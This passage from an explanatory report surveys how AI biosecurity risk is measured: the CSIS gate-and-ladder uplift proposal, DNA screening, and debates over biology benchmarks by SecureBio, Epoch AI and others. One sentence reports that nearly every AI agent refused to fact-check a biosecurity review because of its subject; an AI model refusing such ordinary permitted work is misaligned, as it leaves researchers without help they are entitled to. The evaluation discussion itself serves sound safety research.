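In an essay for the think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno proposes measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. Musheno calls the point at which the harm becomes feasible a "gate", and the money, expertise, materials and other resources needed to reach it a "ladder". The actor already has some of these resources, and a model may supply some of the missing ones. Testers would report which resources the model supplies, how this changes the speed, scale or reliability of an attack, and which physical obstacles remain.

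For example, scientists recently used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. The same AI might therefore help a well-equipped laboratory a great deal but barely help a novice.

This approach works for an unlisted route if testers measure the distance by comparing what an actor achieves with and without the model, since the model can then use any route. Testers who count rungs instead assume they know which ones the actor needs, but a model might make some of them unnecessary. CSIS gives no formula for the distance. Its proposal to compare novices, experts, organisations and states would also require many separate studies, and researchers cannot recruit real attackers for any of them.

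Physical barriers, such as limits on access to controlled materials, still work whichever route a model takes. CSIS therefore recommends stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but reports that an update to the US screening framework, due in August 2025, is still unfinished. This protection depends on suppliers and governments, so testing the model cannot show that it works. It also does little to stop someone who already has the materials.

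### What skill tests are still good for

Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, asks how far biology tests are from an estimate of actual risk. The preprint reviews hundreds of papers, including work on benchmarks, uplift trials, DNA screening and attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models. A review needs no new experiments, but it can cover only published work. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Checking the evidence also takes time. Turner tried to have AI agents verify the review's facts, but nearly every model refused because of the subject, so Turner checked them by hand.

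The distance can even vary between models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that some tests of biological sequences can be solved from simple features such as length. The same test may therefore measure biological ability in one model and trivial pattern-matching in another. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight companies and found that the public benchmarks they used had all quickly become too easy, with uncertain implications for risk.

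SecureBio's essay defends these tests by comparing them to the laboratory experiments that precede a drug's clinical trials. It estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, although LAB-Bench evidently cost far more. Running an existing benchmark on another model costs a fraction of the development price, needs no participants and involves no dangerous materials. Developers can therefore test every model before release and compare it with earlier ones, which is impractical with trials that need participants. SecureBio argues that people who dismiss such tests entirely are demanding evidence that the field cannot afford to produce at the pace of new releases.

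The tests are also still informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but some hard ones do. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. Developers who watch only a benchmark's overall score could miss this early warning.

SecureBio also thinks that a poor score can help rule out a danger if testers have properly elicited the model's abilities. But a model that scores poorly on one step may still be dangerous if it has a route that avoids that step, and SecureBio warns that wrongly ruling out a danger is much worse than a false alarm. A rising score can show that a barrier has weakened. If novices used to fail at a step because models gave them bad advice, and new models reliably give good advice, that step is less of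 a barrier, even if the model also has a route around it.
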